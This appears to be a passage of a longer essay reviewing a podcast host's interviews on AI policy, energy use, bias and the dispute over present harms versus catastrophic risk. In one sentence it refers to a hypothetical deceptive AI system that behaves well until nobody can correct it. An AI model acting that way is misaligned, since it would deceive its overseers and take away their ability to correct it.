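Jeremie Harris discussed alignment and AI policy with Bashir in June 2023. Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which recommended in a 2024 report for the US State Department that companies be required to get government permission to train the most powerful models.

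### Nathan Benaich's yearly reviews

Nathan Benaich is more sceptical of broad regulation. His firm, Air Street Capital, invests in AI companies, including ElevenLabs and Synthesia, which make synthetic voices and video, and Crusoe, which builds computing infrastructure. Rules on synthetic media and local opposition to data centres could both cost him money.

The outlines of his three most recent reviews with Bashir show a shift in emphasis. Regulation took up about 15 minutes in December 2023, 16 a year later and four in January 2026. Sections with headings about safety took up six minutes in 2023 and nearly ten in 2026. The 2024 outline has no such heading, though the discussion of regulation may have included some safety.

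By January 2026 the concerns were more technical. One was whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and whether keeping that reasoning readable makes the model worse. Another was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The outline includes the phrase "Pandora's box is open" and a suggestion to control distribution instead.

A heading also describes cybersecurity as a bigger risk than existential risk, but it doesn't indicate whether that means more likely or more severe, or whether Benaich and Bashir agreed. The claim is easy to accept if it is about likelihood, because criminals already attack computer systems every day. It is plainly wrong if it is about severity, since extinction would be worse.

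The same notes describe the EU AI Act as "born before GPT-4" and taking effect in a world shaped by GPT-7. The dates are roughly fair, since the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, two years before GPT-4, and OpenAI had reached GPT-6 by late 2026. But legislators added rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act, so it isn't simply outdated. The notes also report that only three member states were compliant by late 2025, which is good evidence that administration was slow but much weaker evidence that the rules are bad.

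Benaich and Bashir compared blanket laws with regulation by sector, and the outline includes a complaint that experiments by US states create "stochasticity", or unpredictability. The complaint has some merit, since developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York but 15 days in California, according to The Paypers ("New York RAISE Act", November 2026). A company could cope by meeting the shorter deadline everywhere.

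One of the January episode's two closing predictions for 2026 was that a Chinese laboratory, probably Z.ai or DeepSeek, would overtake the Americans at the frontier, most likely in scientific reasoning. By early December this hadn't happened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models, and the best Chinese ones were still some months behind, as in January, when the notes cited an estimate of seven months.

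The other prediction, that local opposition to data centres would influence the US midterm elections, was more accurate. "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (WilmerHale, November 2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026) concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So the prediction was right, though even a small influence would have been enough. According to the January notes, Benaich's earlier forecasts were also mixed, with good results on regulation and politics but poor ones on consolidation among chip companies and on AI video games.

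## Present harms, future risks and how the host handled disagreement

The comparison between cybersecurity and extinction in Benaich's last interview is part of a longer dispute among people who worry about AI. Some think talk of extinction diverts money, researchers and legislators' time from people AI is harming now. Others answer that a catastrophe would harm far more people, and that nobody can prepare for one after it has begun. Bashir discussed this dispute directly with Seth Lazar in May 2024, five weeks after releasing an interview with Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's present harms.

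### Luccioni's measurements

Before the interview, Luccioni had argued in a 2023 TED talk, "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think", that people should worry less about future catastrophes and more about carbon emissions, copyright and bias. The outline in The Gradient's *Sasha Luccioni* has no heading on existential risk, and most of the hour covers her own studies. That focus suits her argument, since researchers can measure present harms.

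For "Power Hungry Processing", Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell ran 88 models on ten kinds of task and measured the electricity each used per 1,000 uses. Sorting text into categories took 0.002 kilowatt-hours on average, writing text 0.047 and making images 2.9, about 1,450 times as much as sorting text. The least efficient image model used roughly half a smartphone charge per picture. General-purpose models also used more energy than small models built for a single task, even when both did that task.

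Another study found that the electricity used to run the training computation for BLOOM, an open language model, produced about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Including the manufacture of the equipment and the power it drew while idle doubled the total to about 50 tonnes.

These figures date from 2022 and 2023, and the models are long out of date, but Luccioni has continued her measurements. In TWIML AI's *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models with Sasha Luccioni*, she discussed a scheme to help users choose models by energy efficiency, and Hugging Face launched a public version in February 2025. In December 2025, she and a colleague reported that models that reason at length before answering used, on average, about 30 times as much energy as models that don't.

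Ratings help a customer choose between two models, but they don't limit how much the customer uses either one. Luccioni and Bashir spent nearly three minutes on this problem, the Jevons paradox, in which making a technology more efficient increases total consumption of a resource because people use the technology so much more. If a company halves the electricity needed for each answer and its users ask for three times as many, total consumption rises by half.

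Data centres' total electricity use is rising. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World ("AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds", April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects that to reach 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable ("IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030", November 2026).

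The interview's longest section on a single paper, at nearly 13 minutes, covers "Stable Bias", a study of bias in image generators. Luccioni and her colleagues asked DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion for portraits of people in about 150 occupations. Because the people in these portraits were invented and had no real gender or ethnicity to look up, the researchers also requested portraits with the gender and ethnicity stated. They grouped those by visual similarity, checked which groups the occupational portraits resembled, and compared the results with US employment statistics.

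All three systems under-represented marginalised groups, and DALL·E 2 was the least diverse. For prompts such as "CEO" or "director", it produced white men 97 per cent of the time. The reference portraits come from the same systems and contain the same stereotypes, which weakens the method. A result as lopsided as 97 per cent would probably remain with a better method, but small differences between the systems might not.

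### Does one worry crowd out the other?

In April 2023, Bashir had touched on the dispute over resources with Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy director, who had led work on bias and social impact at OpenAI. The outline for her episode includes a heading on what constitutes safety "and who gets resourced", but that part of the conversation lasted a minute and a half.

The Gradient's *Seth Lazar* (2024) spends seven minutes on whether work on current harms competes with work on future ones. In the introduction, Bashir promises an explanation of why managing near-term and long-term risks "isn't always zero-sum". Lazar's own lab reprinted that wording in MINT Lab's *Seth on the The Gradient Podcast*, so he presumably accepted it. At a Canberra colloquium in March 2024, Lazar had also argued that current and catastrophic risks could be addressed together, including through regulation, according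 to an attendee's report in Higher Education Whisperer's *Catastrophic Risks in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Suppose, for example, that a regulator has £10 million, and that checking models for discrimination and checking them for dangerous capabilities would each cost £6 million. The regulator couldn't afford both as separate programmes. But £3 million of each budget would pay for the same legal powers to inspect a model, secure access to it and staff who know how to test it. If the programmes shared these, they would cost £9 million together, and the regulator could afford both.

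Present harms and future risks can also have the same cause. The longest section of Lazar's outline, at eleven and a half minutes, is about power, coordination problems and company incentives. A company that fears losing customers to a faster rival has a reason to skimp on testing for both bias and catastrophic risks. A law requiring every company to do both kinds of testing would remove that reason.

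Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025 as "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms". Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which worried them more in any case. This is some direct evidence against the simplest version of the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. However, a parliamentary committee with 20 hours for hearings has to take time from one topic to give more to another, even if its members worry about both.

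People focused on present harms can reasonably reply to Lazar that sharing an institution doesn't mean sharing control of it. If the regulator's funders care mainly about extinction, its staff will learn to test for bioweapons, and someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program will still have nobody to complain to.

People focused on catastrophe can reply that work on present harms only partly overlaps with work on future risks. Neither an energy rating nor a bias audit would catch the kind of system Hubinger worries about, which behaves well until nobody can correct it. Finding one takes research that may have no use today and needs separate funding.

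Both replies are right, and both are consistent with the claim that the conflict isn't *always* zero-sum. Lazar's position works well for laws on testing, disclosure and access, but not for a graduate student, who has only one career and must choose how to use it.

### Feasibility, pauses and technical fixes

Lazar and Bashir then spent 13 minutes on "feasibility horizons". The notes don't define the term, but it most likely refers to how far ahead people can tell what will be technically possible, and so how far ahead they can usefully make moral arguments about a technology.

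That reading fits Lazar's paper from the same spring, "Frontier AI Ethics". He describes one group of critics who see nothing new in generative AI and another who focus on a perhaps distant threat to humanity's survival. He instead studies how existing systems are likely to change society over the next five to ten years.

This rule is sensible for philosophers, who otherwise risk writing about machines that nobody will build, but it is riskier for governments. In 2024 few people would have expected AI systems to do much of a laboratory's research within two years, yet by late 2026 such systems existed. When timelines are that uncertain, governments have to begin some preparation before anyone can say exactly what it is for.

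The next six minutes of the interview cover safety guarantees, the speed of progress and the "Pause AI" letter. This was presumably the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The outline doesn't show whether Lazar supported the letter.

A fixed six-month pause is hard to defend if nobody knows what it is for, and more recent proposals are more specific. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

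Lazar's objection to purely technical fixes is easier to document, because he and the sociologist Alondra Nelson had set it out in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in 2023. They argued for a sociotechnical approach, which considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In their view, technologists shouldn't decide alone which risks count or whose values a safe system should follow.

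A bank, for example, might adjust its lending model until it approves two ethnic groups at the same rate. If the bank has no appeals process, the change doesn't help an applicant whom the model rejected because of a clerical error. The same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk. A laboratory could build an off switch that works perfectly but fail to use it in time because its managers know a competitor is a month behind.

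But even the wisest managers need an off switch that works, so although the sociotechnical view is a good argument against relying on engineering alone, it gives little reason to do less of it.

### Arguing with people who aren't there

Between late March 2023 and January 2026, Bashir didn't pair opponents in any interview on these subjects, so no guest, including Luccioni and Lazar, had to answer someone from the other side. When two guests appeared together, they were usually on the same side, like Ramani and Wang, who co-wrote their essay.

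The podcast presented opposing outlooks in separate episodes. On 4 January 2024 Bashir released an interview with the roboticist Eric Jang, called "AI is Good For You" after Jang's book. The outline in The Gradient's *Eric Jang* gives two and a half minutes to a positive future with AGI, a minute and a half to a negative one, and then four minutes to military uses. The podcast followed this three weeks later with the historian Benjamin Breen on the appeal of doomerism, and three weeks after that with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose outline ends with the ambiguous "Stop trying to build AGI". Regular listeners heard Jang's enthusiasm and Thompson's worry within six weeks, but had to work out for themselves how the guests would have responded to one another.

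Instead, Bashir usually presented the missing side himself. The clearest case is his June 2023 interview with Jeremie Harris, who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. They spent five minutes on a segment headed "Daniel tries to steel man / defend anti-longtermist arguments (nicely :) )", in which Bashir tried to present those arguments in their strongest form.

Bashir also brought in opponents through their writing. He and Divyansh Kaushik, a policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, spent ten minutes on what Jeremy Howard, Connor Leahy and Andrew Maynard had said about governing AI. Howard had warned against controls on powerful models, while Leahy wanted strict ones, and the episode notes link to all three. Solaiman had worked on OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages. In the notes to her interview, Bashir linked to a 2019 open letter by Hugh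 Zhang, his colleague at *The Gradient*, that urged the company to release the model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, was a subject in two interviews within seven weeks, first with Aaronson and then with Harris, but wasn't a guest in this period. In his note on the Aaronson interview, Bashir jokes about his own pronunciation: "+ Daniel pronounces Eliezer wrong".

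Where Bashir's own sympathies show, they lean mildly against longtermism. He volunteered to defend its critics to Harris, and he made a half-retracted joke mocking effective altruists' epistemics. However, the links for Thorstad's interview include a post called "What David likes about EA". Bashir also seems to have challenged sceptics, judging by the outline of Ramani and Wang's interview. Its "Counterarguments" section lasts nearly 14 minutes, almost three times as long as his defence of the anti-longtermists.

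These figures measure time, and five minutes of hard questions can test a guest more than 14 minutes of friendly ones. The notes can't show whether the host pressed Harris harder than Thorstad or Lazar.

The single-guest format has advantages over debates. Lazar could spend 13 minutes on one unfamiliar concept, where most opponents would have interrupted, and Thorstad could build slowly to his argument about existential risk. Debates tend to reward the quicker speaker and push people towards the most extreme version of their views.

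The drawback is that the absent side depends on how much of its case Bashir had read and could remember. The outline of Thorstad's episode lists a "back and forth with longtermists", but that section lasts less than 90 seconds. A longtermist guest could have asked why the danger shouldn't fall sharply after this century, heard Thorstad's answer and objected again. Bashir could ask the first question, but he had less reason than a committed opponent to keep objecting.

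The order of the interviews made this worse. Thorstad was a research affiliate at Lazar's lab, so the two interviews about catastrophic risk in May 2024 were both with critics connected to the same lab. Dalrymple, the next guest to set out the case for concern at length, appeared 15 weeks after Lazar, and his outline doesn't mention Lazar or Thorstad.

Return visits could easily have closed some of the gap, because a returning guest can answer criticism made since the last interview. Jang did return, but his second interview begins with less than five minutes of updates on his own work, and no critic's name appears in the outline.
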